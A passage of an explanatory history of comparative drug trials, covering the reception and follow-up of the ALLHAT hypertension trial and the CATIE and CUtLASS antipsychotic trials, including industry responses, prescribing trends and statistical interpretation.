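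Walmsley had a point about causation. ALLHAT had no placebo group, so it could not show whether a drug caused heart failure or only prevented less of it than chlorthalidone did. But a doctor choosing between that drug and chlorthalidone has the same reason to prefer chlorthalidone either way.

Her point about risk concerns the size of the harm more than its existence. A review published in 2022, *Efficacy and safety of adrenergic alpha-1 receptor antagonists in older adults*, gives ALLHAT's final doxazosin figures by age. The relative risk of heart failure was 1.76 even in patients under 65, and 1.89 in older ones. Low-risk patients would still suffer far fewer extra cases than the 37 per 1,000 that ALLHAT found over four years, because their underlying risk of heart failure is lower. But every ALLHAT patient had some extra risk factor, so the trial could not measure the effect in people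 who had none.

The committee agreed that doctors should hear about the trial, but not on how or when. It voted against the boxed warning and left the next step to the FDA, according to The Pharma Letter's *Cardura safety mulled by FDA panel*. It also wanted more ALLHAT data before any label change. California Healthline's *Panel Agrees to Cardura Warning for Physicians* reports that members opposed telling patients, who "could misinterpret the information". The petitioners' lawyer, Salvatore Graziano, counted eight votes to two in favor of some kind of communication and said he was content.

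Sixteen months after NHLBI judged the evidence strong enough to take thousands of people off doxazosin, the committee thought it too weak to change the label. The two bodies were answering different questions. NHLBI had to decide whether to keep giving volunteers a drug that was doing worse than the alternative. The FDA had approved Cardura because it lowers blood pressure, and ALLHAT did not show otherwise.

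### Norvasc and the results of December 2002

Pfizer's amlodipine, sold as Norvasc, was the world's best-selling drug for hypertension and angina, with sales of $931 million in the first quarter of 2002. ALLHAT found that it matched chlorthalidone on heart attacks and deaths but led to 38% more heart failure.

Pfizer issued a press release on the day the investigators announced the results. Liebman (2003), a television producer who had covered the story, reports in the article *Spin Doctors* that the release said patients should start on a diuretic but left out the heart failure finding. Pfizer also sent television stations a recorded interview in which one of its vice presidents, Michael Berelowitz, called the drugs "equally effective".

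Berelowitz set out Pfizer's position more carefully in *Letter From Pfizer to FRONTLINE* (2003). He wrote that Norvasc had reduced cardiovascular illness and death at rates similar to chlorthalidone's, and that the data did not support calling chlorthalidone clinically superior. Because more than 60% of the patients had needed at least two drugs to reach their blood pressure target, he argued, it would be irresponsible to suggest that a diuretic alone was enough for everyone. He considered controlling blood pressure the most important goal.

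Much of this is accurate, since the two drugs had almost identical results on the primary outcome. But the letter omits heart failure, the one outcome on which the drugs clearly differed and the main reason the investigators preferred the diuretic. Pfizer later took a similar argument to the FDA. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer To Present ALLHAT Analysis At Advisory Committee On Antihypertensive Labeling* describes a planned non-inferiority analysis of Norvasc against chlorthalidone. ALLHAT had not set a non-inferiority margin in advance, so Pfizer would have had to choose one after the results were known.

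Curt Furberg, who led ALLHAT, gave radio interviews and spoke at medical conferences to counter the company's account. He told Liebman that diuretics "don't have any champions", since companies make little profit on generic drugs. He estimated that starting patients on diuretics instead of ACE inhibitors or calcium channel blockers would prevent perhaps 60,000 cases of heart failure and stroke a year. That rough figure depends on how far the rates in ALLHAT's older, high-risk patients apply to everyone with hypertension, and on how many patients would have received a diuretic anyway as a second drug.

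### What doctors prescribed

Alpha-blocker use rose steadily from 1996 to 1999 and fell after the doxazosin result. Stafford and colleagues (2004) found this by tracking prescriptions in two national market-research databases, one drawn from about 20,000 pharmacies and the other from about 3,500 doctors' offices.

| Measure of alpha-blocker use | 1999 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prescription orders | 5.15 million | 3.79 million | −26% |
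| Prescriptions dispensed | 17.2 million | 13.4 million | −22% |
| Use reported by office doctors | 2.26 million | 1.03 million | −54% |

Alpha-blockers also relieve the symptoms of an enlarged prostate, and ALLHAT gave doctors no reason to stop using them for that. This probably explains some of the difference between the pharmacy figures and the doctors' reports. Stafford and colleagues, who included Furberg, looked for other causes of the decline, such as prices, generic versions and competing drugs, and found none that contributed much. They thought the end of alpha-blocker marketing may have sped up the decline. They called the change modest, but the US health research agency, AHRQ, titled its summary *Doctors substantially reduced their prescribing of alpha-blockers for hypertension*.

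ALLHAT had a weaker effect on diuretic prescribing. Before December 2002, 30% to 35% of patients treated for hypertension were taking a diuretic. Stafford put the figure at about 40% a year later, after which it levelled off. Six years after the trial ended, *We Have Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a health policy post on the Health Beat blog, concluded that the findings had still had little effect on prescribing.

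NHLBI tried to increase ALLHAT's effect on prescribing by copying the drug companies' methods. It trained 147 of the trial's investigators to visit doctors and explain ALLHAT and the new national guidelines, and they reached about 18,500 clinicians. Stafford and colleagues (2010) found that prescriptions for thiazide-type diuretics rose by 8.7% in counties with these visits and 3.9% in counties without them. The visits were not assigned at random, so some of the difference could be because the visited counties were already more receptive. Even if the visits caused the whole difference, their effect was small, but most doctors got only one presentation, whereas drug company representatives visit repeatedly for years.

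Marketing is the obvious explanation for the poor result. Companies promoted Norvasc and the newer angiotensin-receptor blockers (ARBs) heavily, and no one promoted chlorthalidone. The fall in alpha-blocker prescribing also supports this explanation, since doctors had only to stop prescribing a drug that its maker no longer promoted and that every competitor was glad to replace.

But promotion cannot fully explain the prescribing pattern, because lisinopril lost its US patent in 2002 and still became one of the country's most prescribed drugs. By then generic manufacturers were making it, and they had no more reason to advertise it than chlorthalidone. The diuretic had also lost much of its price advantage. In 2002 it cost a small fraction of what the brands did, but cheap generic lisinopril was arriving just as the results came out, and cheap generic amlodipine followed in 2007. A doctor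 who thought the drugs roughly equal could no longer save the patient much by choosing the diuretic.

Combination treatment also made the order of the drugs less important. *Effects of Posttrial Antihypertensive Drugs on Morbidity and Mortality* (Du, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) traced the prescriptions of 8,007 surviving ALLHAT participants through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. In 2007, 68% of those who had started on chlorthalidone were taking some kind of diuretic, compared with 63% of those who had started on amlodipine and 64% of those who had started on lisinopril. Only 2.3% of the chlorthalidone group were taking a thiazide-type diuretic alone.

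Finally, many specialists did not accept the investigators' conclusion.

### The scientific objections

The first complaint was that blood pressure had not fallen equally in each ALLHAT group. By the last reading before the trial ended, systolic pressure had fallen by 10.5 mm Hg on chlorthalidone, 10.0 on amlodipine and 8.8 on lisinopril. Doxazosin had also lowered it by 2 to 3 mm Hg less than chlorthalidone, although Furberg (2001) described the reductions as similar. Critics said the trial had therefore measured the benefit of lower blood pressure rather than any special quality of diuretics.

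The difference in blood pressure between the treatment groups could explain some of the extra strokes on lisinopril, but hardly any of the extra heart failure on amlodipine. The investigators also answered more generally that a doctor choosing a drug is also choosing how well it lowers blood pressure. If patients who start on lisinopril end up with higher blood pressure in practice, that is a reason not to start them on it.

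Whether patients on lisinopril would have higher blood pressure in practice depends on the second objection, which concerns the add-on drugs. A diuretic works especially well with an ACE inhibitor such as lisinopril, but ALLHAT steered doctors away from that combination. Atenolol, one of the drugs it offered instead, adds relatively little to an ACE inhibitor because both act partly on the same hormone system. If the investigators had let everyone add a diuretic, most patients in every group would soon have been taking one, and the trial could no longer have compared the drugs properly. The investigators could defend the rule as necessary for a clean test, but it makes ALLHAT a better guide to lisinopril without a diuretic than to lisinopril as doctors use it.

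Heart failure was the most disputed result because the case against the newer drugs rested largely on it. *Cardiovascular adverse effects of common non-oncologic medications*, a recent review (Bahit, Agudo-Quilez and colleagues, 2026), lists three explanations other than heart damage for the excess of heart failure on doxazosin, including a smaller fall in blood pressure and misdiagnosis. Some blood-pressure drugs, especially amlodipine, make the ankles swell, which a doctor could mistake for heart failure. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, reduces swelling, so this error would favour it.

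Several findings count against misdiagnosis as the main cause. The excess of heart failure on amlodipine was as large among cases that were fatal or needed a hospital stay (relative risk 1.35), and ankle swelling seldom puts anyone in hospital. The trial's own check of hospital records also confirmed most of the diagnoses, in similar proportions in every group. Furberg later cited unpublished figures, in a debate with Swedish doctors, showing that about 30% of the patients admitted with heart failure had died, whichever drug they were on. If many of the amlodipine cases had been ankle swelling, their death rate should have been lower.

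The third explanation is that ALLHAT unmasked heart failure that was already there. Most participants stopped taking their earlier blood-pressure drugs when they joined, and some of those drugs were diuretics. A diuretic can keep a person with a weak heart free of symptoms by removing excess fluid. If that person switches to doxazosin, fluid may build up within weeks, and the trial then records a new case of heart failure. Someone who switches to chlorthalidone, also a diuretic, stays protected. *Doxazosin GITS (gastrointestinal therapeutic system) is an actor to consider*, a favourable review of a slow-release form of the drug, also raises this possibility.

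The timing of the heart failure cases gives some support to the unmasking explanation. Davis and colleagues (2006) found in the trial's data that heart failure in the first year was 2.22 times as common on amlodipine as on chlorthalidone, and 2.08 times as common on lisinopril. After the first year the figures were 1.22 and 0.96. Unmasking would produce an early excess like this. But the excess was no larger among patients who had been taking drugs before the trial, which is hard to reconcile with unmasking as the whole explanation, and a smaller excess persisted on amlodipine. The question is still open for lisinopril, because its disadvantage was confined to the first year, when a diuretic's quick effect on fluid would also show most clearly.

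Later studies of alpha-blockers have not settled the dispute over doxazosin. The 2022 review cites one study in which men with enlarged prostates had 22% more heart failure on alpha-blockers than on no medication, and another in which patients on alpha-blockers had 8% fewer cardiac events than patients on other blood-pressure drugs. Neither study assigned treatment at random, so differences in the patients' underlying health may explain either result.

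Other critics said that ALLHAT's patients, who were older and at high risk, were unlike those in an ordinary doctor's practice. The proportion of Black patients was also roughly three times that in the US population, which made lisinopril look worse overall because ACE inhibitors work less well in Black patients on average. This second objection is sound for lisinopril, whose extra risk of combined cardiovascular disease was 19% among Black patients and 6% among everyone else, where the confidence interval just reached 1. It is much weaker for amlodipine, which did not show the same racial difference. The investigators recruited older people with other risk factors because most heart attacks and strokes occur in such people.

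The last major objection concerned diabetes. Patients developed it more often on chlorthalidone than on the newer drugs, but this did not lead to more heart attacks or deaths during the trial. Because diabetes damages arteries over decades, critics warned that a trial averaging five years was too short to show the harm. Testing this required following the patients for longer.

### ANBP2, ACCOMPLISH and the Veterans Affairs trial

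Critics of ALLHAT could cite results from two other trials against it. The Second Australian National Blood Pressure Study (ANBP2) appeared in early 2003, two months after ALLHAT, and ACCOMPLISH, which tested drug combinations, appeared in 2008. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a health system for veterans, published a third relevant trial in 2022. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 favours the treatment named first.

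| Trial | Funder | Patients | Comparison | Hazard ratio, main outcome (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANBP2 (2003) | Australian government bodies, with Merck | 6,083 | ACE inhibitor v. diuretic | 0.89 (0.79–1.00) |
| ACCOMPLISH (2008) | Novartis | 11,506 | Benazepril + amlodipine v. benazepril + hydrochlorothiazide | 0.80 (0.72–0.90) |
| VA trial (2022) | VA | 13,523 | Chlorthalidone v. hydrochlorothiazide | 1.04 (0.94–1.16) |

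ANBP2 recruited people aged 65 to 84 from Australian family practices and followed them for about four years. Its main outcome was any cardiovascular event or death from any cause. Blood pressure fell by the same amount in both groups, so the first objection to ALLHAT does not apply. The ACE inhibitor group did slightly better on the main outcome, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.05). The advantage appeared only in men, although the difference between the sexes could easily have been due to chance. There were more fatal strokes in the ACE inhibitor group.

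ANBP2 was also much smaller than ALLHAT, and its doctors and patients knew which drug they were using. That can affect who goes to hospital, even though the committee that classified the events did not know. Merck, which had developed enalapril, the ACE inhibitor the trial recommended, helped fund the trial, but so did public bodies. The results of the two trials conflict less than their headlines did. Nearly all the Australian patients were white, and ALLHAT's non-Black patients had done only slightly worse on lisinopril than on the diuretic. Together, the trials suggest that the two drug classes are close to equal in such patients if they lower blood pressure equally.

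ACCOMPLISH was a bigger challenge to ALLHAT. Its patients, all at high risk, took a single pill combining the ACE inhibitor benazepril with either amlodipine or hydrochlorothiazide, the diuretic American doctors prescribe most. The trial stopped early, after an average of three years, because the amlodipine group was doing much better. Cardiovascular events had occurred in 9.6% of that group and 11.8% of the diuretic group, though their systolic pressure differed by only about 1 mm Hg.

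Novartis, which sold the winning combination as Lotrel, had chosen both the comparator and the outcome. The main outcome combined cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes, angina and certain other heart problems and procedures. It excluded heart failure, where ALLHAT had found the diuretic's clearest advantage. But including heart failure would not have reversed the result, because hospital stays for it were equally common in the two groups, at 1.7%. ACCOMPLISH tested which drug to add to an ACE inhibitor, whereas ALLHAT had tested which drug to start with.

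Defenders of ALLHAT replied that Novartis had picked the wrong diuretic for ACCOMPLISH. Chlorthalidone lasts longer in the body than hydrochlorothiazide and lowers blood pressure more, milligram for milligram, and most of the trials that showed large benefits from diuretics had used it or a similar drug. In their view, Novartis's treatment had outperformed a weak comparator, much as antipsychotic makers' drugs had outperformed rivals given at the wrong dose.

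The VA trial tested that defence. Its investigators randomly assigned patients aged 65 or over who were already taking 25 or 50 mg of hydrochlorothiazide a day to stay on it or switch to chlorthalidone at half the dose. Patients kept their usual doctors, and the investigators collected most results from electronic health records, which made it cheap to enrol more than 13,000 people. After a median of 2.4 years, the main outcome, which included heart failure, had occurred in 10.4% of the chlorthalidone group and 10.0% of the hydrochlorothiazide group. Low potassium was more common on chlorthalidone, at 6.0% against 4.4%.

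At those doses, chlorthalidone was probably not much better than the diuretic most doctors were already using. This weakens one argument against ACCOMPLISH but does not remove it, because ACCOMPLISH gave 12.5 to 25 mg of hydrochlorothiazide, so some of its patients got less than any VA patient did. The VA patients had also tolerated hydrochlorothiazide before they joined, and most had reasonable blood pressure on it, so there was less room for a switch to help. Chlorthalidone did appear better among VA patients who had already had a heart attack or stroke (hazard ratio 0.73), but this was one subgroup in a trial with no overall difference. The result also supports the ALLHAT investigators' untested inference that their finding applied to thiazide-type diuretics in general.

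### Twenty-three years of follow-up

ALLHAT's investigators kept tracking its participants through national death records and Medicare claims. The latest report, *Mortality and Morbidity Among Individuals With Hypertension Receiving a Diuretic, ACE Inhibitor* (Yamal, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), covers 32,804 people for up to 23 years after they joined. It excludes the doxazosin group because NHLBI had stopped it early, and the Canadian patients because the researchers could not trace their deaths.

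The main outcome was death from heart attack, stroke or heart failure. By 23 years, 23.7% of the chlorthalidone group, 21.6% of the amlodipine group and 23.8% of the lisinopril group had died of one of these causes. After adjustment for the patients' characteristics at the start, the hazard ratio relative to chlorthalidone was 0.97 for amlodipine (0.89 to 1.05) and 1.06 for lisinopril (0.97 to 1.15). About 80% of each group had died, counting all causes.

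Rates of heart failure, the centre of the dispute, no longer differed between the groups. Over the whole period, the hazard ratio for a hospital stay or death from heart failure, compared with the diuretic, was 1.02 for amlodipine and 1.04 for lisinopril. An earlier follow-up, to 2006, had still found a 12% higher risk on amlodipine. The benefit of starting on a diuretic seems to have lasted roughly as long as the groups were taking different drugs, and it never led to a difference in deaths.

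The evidence on stroke is less clear. Deaths from stroke were 19% more frequent in the lisinopril group after adjustment (hazard ratio 1.19, 1.03 to 1.37), but the unadjusted hazard ratio was 1.10, with an interval that included 1. Yamal and colleagues also made dozens of comparisons, and none of the differences in the study remained significant after they applied a standard correction for this. They still concluded that ACE inhibitors carried a higher risk of stroke, arguing that the pattern matched the original trial. That is a reasonable argument for taking the finding seriously, but most of the excess arose during the trial itself, so the later years don't independently confirm it.

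The warning about diabetes has not come true for the group as a whole, as people who began on chlorthalidone did not die sooner than the others. Among patients who already had diabetes in the 1990s, however, deaths from coronary heart disease were 12% less frequent on lisinopril than on chlorthalidone (hazard ratio 0.88, 0.79 to 0.97). This was one of many subgroup results, and the original trial had not found it.

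All these long-term figures are hard to interpret because after 2002 the patients learned which drug they had been taking, and their doctors could prescribe anything. By 2007 thiazide-type diuretics were almost as common in the amlodipine and lisinopril groups (about 40%) as in the chlorthalidone group (44%). The 23 years of follow-up thus cover five years on different drugs and many years on similar ones. Du and colleagues tried to address this by comparing patients according to the drugs they took after 2007. Those on ACE inhibitors or ARBs had 26% higher mortality than those on diuretics. But doctors had chosen these drugs, often because a patient had kidney disease, diabetes or a weak heart, and the statistical adjustments may not have removed the resulting differences between the groups.

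### What the guidelines recommend now

ALLHAT's influence on official advice was strongest at first. In May 2003 the US national committee on hypertension, relying heavily on the trial, recommended thiazide-type diuretics for most patients with uncomplicated high blood pressure, alone or with another drug. By 2014 the experts appointed to write the next guideline were recommending four classes equally for most patients: thiazide-type diuretics, calcium channel blockers, ACE inhibitors and ARBs. For Black patients they recommended starting with a diuretic or a calcium channel blocker, which reflects ALLHAT's results for lisinopril.

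The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology kept the same four classes in their 2017 and 2025 guidelines. The 2025 edition advises starting with two drugs from different classes, ideally in one pill, when blood pressure is 140/90 or higher. ALLHAT's question of which single drug to use first therefore now applies mainly to people with milder hypertension. Britain's guidelines depart further from the trial's advice. They start most people aged 55 or over on a calcium channel blocker and most younger people on an ACE inhibitor or ARB, and add a diuretic later.

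Use of alpha-blockers for high blood pressure has not recovered. The 2014 panel cited ALLHAT when it advised against starting treatment with one, and the American guidelines now treat them as a later option, mainly for men who also have an enlarged prostate.

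## CATIE and CUtLASS compare old and new antipsychotics, 2001–2009

While ALLHAT was still running, the US government began another large comparative trial, of drugs for schizophrenia. The illness, which causes hallucinations, delusions and disordered thinking, affected about 2.4 million Americans at the time, most of whom needed medication for many years. The Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE) compared four newer drugs with one from the 1950s. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) paid for a smaller trial with a similar purpose, CUtLASS.

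### The claims for the newer drugs

Doctors have treated schizophrenia with antipsychotic drugs since the 1950s. The first-generation drugs block dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. They reduce hallucinations and delusions but often cause extrapyramidal symptoms, which include stiffness, tremor and restlessness. Some patients who take them for years develop tardive dyskinesia, involuntary movements that can be permanent.

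Clozapine worked without causing these movement problems, and it helped many patients who had not responded to other drugs. But it can cause a fatal loss of white blood cells, so patients need regular blood tests, and doctors usually reserve it for people who have not improved on other drugs. Companies tried to reproduce its benefits without that risk, introducing risperidone, olanzapine and quetiapine in the 1990s and ziprasidone in 2001.

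Shôn Lewis, who led CUtLASS, and Jeffrey Lieberman, who led CATIE, recall the claims for these second-generation drugs in *CATIE and CUtLASS* (2008). Supporters said the drugs worked better against hallucinations and delusions, low mood, and "negative" symptoms such as a lack of emotion and interest. They also said that patients would tolerate the drugs better and think more clearly, and that the drugs would pay for themselves by reducing the need for other care. Worldwide sales of antipsychotics grew 30-fold from the late 1980s, to more than $15 billion a year.

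By the time CATIE's results were published, the newer drugs had 90% of the US market, according to the trial's main report, *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues, 2005). They cost roughly ten times as much as the older drugs.

The evidence for the newer antipsychotics was mixed. *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effect on Quality of Life* (Jones, Barnes and colleagues, 2006), the report of the main CUtLASS trial, cites two systematic reviews that found the two generations about equally effective against hallucinations and delusions, and a third that favoured the newer drugs. Most company trials lasted only four to eight weeks, and they usually compared the new drug with haloperidol, often at a high dose. Haloperidol is one of the older drugs most likely to cause extrapyramidal symptoms, so almost any newer drug would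 look better tolerated by comparison.

### How CATIE worked

The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), part of the NIH, started CATIE and published its protocol for comment. Between January 2001 and December 2004, the investigators enrolled 1,493 patients at 57 sites in 24 states. The sites included university clinics, state mental health agencies, Veterans Affairs hospitals and private practices.

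The trial enrolled patients aged 18 to 65. It excluded people in their first episode of schizophrenia and people who had not responded to adequate treatment. Patients could have other illnesses or drug problems and could take other medicines, but not a second antipsychotic. Such broad entry rules are typical of a pragmatic trial, which tests how well a treatment works in ordinary care rather than under ideal conditions. The patients' average age was 41, three-quarters were men, and they had first taken an antipsychotic an average of 14 years earlier.

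| Drug | Brand and maker | Daily dose allowed | Average dose taken | Patients assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | Zyprexa, Eli Lilly | 7.5 to 30 mg | 20.1 mg | 336 |
| Quetiapine | Seroquel, AstraZeneca | 200 to 800 mg | 543 mg | 337 |
| Risperidone | Risperdal, Janssen | 1.5 to 6 mg | 3.9 mg | 341 |
| Ziprasidone | Geodon, Pfizer | 40 to 160 mg | 113 mg | 185 |
| Perphenazine | Trilafon, Schering-Plough | 8 to 32 mg | 20.8 mg | 261 |

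The table leaves out 33 patients from one site because the investigators doubted the integrity of the site's data. They discarded the data before they knew who had taken which drug.

The trial was double-blind and lasted up to 18 months for each patient. All the drugs came in identical capsules, and doctors prescribed one to four a day. Patients have to take quetiapine and ziprasidone twice a day, so half of those on the other drugs also took their capsules twice a day to keep the schedule from revealing the drug. The investigators added ziprasidone in January 2002, after the FDA had approved it and about 40% of the patients had enrolled. They therefore compared it with the other drugs only among patients who enrolled from then on.

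Perphenazine represented the first-generation drugs in CATIE. NIMH (2005) explained that haloperidol would have been an unpopular choice because of its movement side effects, whereas perphenazine was effective and less likely to cause them. The investigators also kept the perphenazine dose low to limit these side effects.

The CATIE investigators randomly assigned the 231 patients who already had tardive dyskinesia only to the newer drugs, in case perphenazine, a first-generation drug, made the condition worse. They also left these patients out of every comparison with perphenazine, so those comparisons are fair but apply only to patients without tardive dyskinesia.

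The primary outcome was the time until a patient stopped the assigned drug for any reason, such as hearing voices again or intolerable weight gain. Company trials usually measured symptoms on a rating scale. Lieberman and colleagues chose stopping because patients with schizophrenia often stop or change their drugs, and because the decision reflects both the patient's and the doctor's judgement of benefits and side effects. They also recorded the reason for stopping and measured symptoms separately.

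### Who paid, and what the drug makers did

NIMH paid for CATIE, with support from the Foundation of Hope in Raleigh, North Carolina. The trial cost $42.6 million, or about $29,000 per patient, which was roughly nine times ALLHAT's cost per participant. Patients saw a study doctor every month, and the investigators could not rely on routine hospital records for outcomes such as symptoms.

The drug makers donated the drugs. Each also advised on the dose of its own product, much as Heres and colleagues later recommended for company trials. The investigators reported that the companies had no other part in the design, analysis or interpretation. Quintiles, a contract research company, packaged the capsules, helped run the trial and analyse the data, and employed one of the main report's 12 authors.

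Eight of the 12 authors had received research money or fees from drug companies. All eight had received some from Eli Lilly, the maker of olanzapine, and seven also had ties to its competitors. The doctors who decided when to stop a drug did not know which one the patient was taking, so these ties are unlikely to have affected the results directly. The ties could have had more influence on decisions made before the trial began, such as the choice of doses.

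### The phase 1 results

CATIE's first phase compared all five drugs. Most patients in every group stopped taking their drug before 18 months. Overall, 1,061 of the 1,432 patients who had taken at least one dose (74%) stopped early, after a median of six months.

| Outcome | Olanzapine | Perphenazine | Quetiapine | Risperidone | Ziprasidone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for any reason | 64% | 75% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
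| Median time to stopping | 9.2 months | 5.6 months | 4.6 months | 4.8 months | 3.5 months |
| Stopped because the drug did not work well enough | 15% | 25% | 28% | 27% | 24% |
| Stopped because of side effects | 19% | 16% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Went into hospital with worse schizophrenia | 11% | 16% | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Gained more than 7% of body weight | 30% | 12% | 16% | 14% | 7% |

Olanzapine, one of the heavily promoted newer drugs, did best on the primary outcome. Patients stopped taking it at 0.63 times the rate for quetiapine (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.76) and 0.75 times the rate for risperidone (0.62 to 0.90), and both differences were statistically significant. Patients on olanzapine also had the fewest hospital stays, even after the investigators adjusted for their longer time on the drug. Their symptoms improved most at first, although that lead shrank over time. CATIE's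 efficacy results supported Eli Lilly's claim that olanzapine was better than the other new drugs.

Olanzapine also did the most harm to patients' weight and metabolism. Those taking it gained 9.4 pounds (4.3 kg) on average, while those on perphenazine lost 2 pounds. After adjustment for time on the drug, cholesterol rose by 9.4 mg/dL on olanzapine and 1.5 on perphenazine. Triglycerides, another blood fat, rose by 40.5 and 9.2 mg/dL. Cholesterol and triglycerides both fell on ziprasidone. Glycosylated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over several months, rose by 0.40 percentage points on olanzapine and 0.09 on perphenazine. These increases raise the risk of diabetes and heart disease, but the trial was too short to show how many patients would develop them.

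The main reason for preferring the newer drugs was to avoid extrapyramidal symptoms, but investigators using rating scales did not find these significantly more common on perphenazine. However, 8% of patients on perphenazine stopped taking it because of these symptoms, compared with 2% to 4% on the newer drugs. Some patients evidently found the symptoms harder to live with than their ratings indicated.

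### What "matched" means here

Patients stopped taking perphenazine at a lower rate than quetiapine or ziprasidone, and at almost the same rate as risperidone. In a September 2005 press release, NIMH said the older drug and three of the newer ones were "equally effective." Pfizer had used the same phrase about Norvasc and chlorthalidone after ALLHAT. Neither trial was designed to show that the drugs were equal.

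CATIE's investigators had expected the newer drugs to do better. The trial had 85% power to detect a difference of 12 percentage points between two newer drugs in the proportion of patients who stopped treatment. Power was 76% for comparisons with perphenazine, whose group was smaller, so the trial would have missed a true difference of that size about one time in four. Power was only 58% for comparisons with ziprasidone.

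The difference between olanzapine and perphenazine narrowly missed statistical significance. Patients stopped olanzapine at 0.78 times the rate of perphenazine (0.63 to 0.96), with a p-value of 0.021. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the investigators were making three comparisons with perphenazine and, as in ALLHAT, set a stricter threshold to allow for this. The smallest of the three p-values had to be no higher than 0.017 (0.05 divided by 3). At that threshold, the confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 1.01, so it barely includes no difference.

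The same data would have shown a statistically significant advantage for olanzapine if it had been the only newer drug in the trial. By 18 months, 11 fewer patients in every 100 had stopped taking olanzapine than perphenazine. Olanzapine also did significantly better on two secondary outcomes. Patients stopped it for lack of efficacy at less than half the rate of perphenazine (hazard ratio 0.47, 0.31 to 0.70), and they spent longer in what the investigators counted as successful treatment. So olanzapine was probably moderately more effective than perphenazine, though the size of the advantage is uncertain, and it caused weight gain.

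The hazard ratio for stopping risperidone, compared with perphenazine, was 1.00, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.23. About 25% of the perphenazine group completed the 18 months on their drug, and the interval is compatible with about 18% to 32% doing so on risperidone. For quetiapine the ratio was 1.14 (0.93 to 1.39), which is compatible with at most a slight advantage over perphenazine. ALLHAT had enough patients to show much more precisely that its drugs had similar effects on heart attacks.

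CATIE's investigators accept that the trial was too small to show non-inferiority. *The NIMH-CATIE Schizophrenia Study* (2011), a commentary by the trial's leaders, calls this a stronger criticism than the others but argues that any advantage of the newer drugs that CATIE missed must be small. That is reasonable for quetiapine. But CATIE cannot rule out that risperidone would keep an extra seven patients in every 100 on treatment, a difference that would matter to many doctors.

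CATIE's evidence against the newer drugs is strongest if the burden of proof was on their makers, who had claimed clear superiority at ten times the price. Three of the four drugs showed no sign of that superiority in 18 months.

### The cost of treatment

*Cost-effectiveness of Second-Generation Antipsychotics and Perphenazine in a Randomized Trial* (Rosenheck, Leslie and colleagues, 2006) compared the costs of the five treatments. It found that patients who started on perphenazine cost less to treat than those who started on the newer drugs, with no significant difference in effectiveness. Their total health care costs averaged $300 to $600 a month less, according to *Latest Round of CATIE Data Sparks Many Questions*, a report in the newspaper *Psychiatric News*. All of the saving came from the price of the drugs, and the newer drugs did not make up for their higher price by reducing the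 cost of other care.

The saving remained when Rosenheck and colleagues assumed the largest available discounts on the newer drugs, and when they counted only the time each patient spent on the first drug. The second check matters because patients could move to another second-generation drug at any time but never to perphenazine. The researchers named the high dropout rate as a limitation and called for longer studies of side effects. *Second-generation antipsychotics* (2007) reviewed the cost study's weaknesses and found its results robust. But the saving depended on drug prices, and risperidone became available as a cheap generic within a few years.

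### The later phases

Patients who stopped their first drug could be randomly assigned another, so CATIE also tested what to try next. Those who had stopped perphenazine could enter a blinded comparison of three newer drugs. After that, or straight after stopping a newer drug, patients could choose between two pathways. One was mainly for people whose drug had not worked, and half of its patients received clozapine. The other was mainly for people who could not tolerate their drug, and half were assigned to ziprasidone. *The Roles of Efficacy, Safety, and Tolerability in Antipsychotic Effectiveness* (Nasrallah, 2007) summarises the results of both pathways, and the table shows the median number of months before patients stopped each drug.

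| Drug | Phase 1 (1,432 patients) | After perphenazine (114) | Clozapine pathway (99) | Ziprasidone pathway (333) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 9.2 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Quetiapine | 4.6 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Risperidone | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Ziprasidone | 3.5 | not tested | not tested | 2.8 |
| Clozapine | not tested | not tested | 10.5 | not tested |
| Perphenazine | 5.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

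The ranking of the newer drugs changed between phases. Quetiapine had the highest rate of stopping in phase 1, but people who had just stopped taking perphenazine stayed on quetiapine longer than on the other two drugs tested, perhaps because it is the least likely of the three to cause the same side effects as perphenazine. These later groups were small, with only 38 patients on each drug after perphenazine, so chance may explain some of the changes.

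Clozapine's advantage was large and consistent with earlier trials in patients whom other drugs had failed. But CATIE did not blind clozapine treatment, because patients taking it needed regular blood tests. Doctors and patients who knew they were using the drug of last resort may have been slower to stop it.

The ziprasidone pathway also showed that weight gain was partly reversible. It included 61 patients who had gained more than 7% of their body weight in phase 1. Of those who then took ziprasidone, 42% lost more than 7%, compared with 20% on risperidone, 7% on quetiapine and none on olanzapine. In phase 3, patients and doctors chose openly from treatments that included a long-acting injection and combinations of two drugs.

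### The British trial

CUtLASS, the Cost Utility of the Latest Antipsychotic Drugs in Schizophrenia Study, tested whether starting a patient on a newer drug was worth the extra money. The NHS's Health Technology Assessment programme funded it, and its investigators worked independently of CATIE's. For the first of its two trials, they recruited 227 people at 14 psychiatric services in England between 1999 and 2002. All of them needed to change drugs because their current one was not working well enough or was causing side effects.

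CUtLASS compared classes of drug rather than single drugs. Before random assignment, each psychiatrist named the first-generation drug and the second-generation drug that would suit the patient best. The trial assigned 118 people to the older class and 109 to the newer one. Among the older drugs, psychiatrists chose sulpiride for about half the patients and haloperidol, the comparator drug companies preferred, for only 8%. Olanzapine was the most common choice among the newer drugs. Doctors and patients knew which drug was prescribed, but the interviewers who assessed the patients did not.

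The primary outcome was a score on the Quality of Life Scale, which rates 21 aspects of a person's life, such as friendships, work and motivation. The investigators expected the newer drugs to do better and decided in advance that a gain of 5 points would be worthwhile.

The average score rose from 43.3 to 53.2 over the year in the older-drug group and from 43.5 to 51.3 in the newer-drug group. Across the three follow-up interviews, people on older drugs scored 1.7 points higher after adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 points in favour of the older drugs to 1.1 in favour of the newer ones. The investigators found no benefit from the newer drugs and could rule out the 5-point benefit they had been looking for. Symptoms and extrapyramidal side effects did not differ significantly either, and patients had no clear preference for one class.

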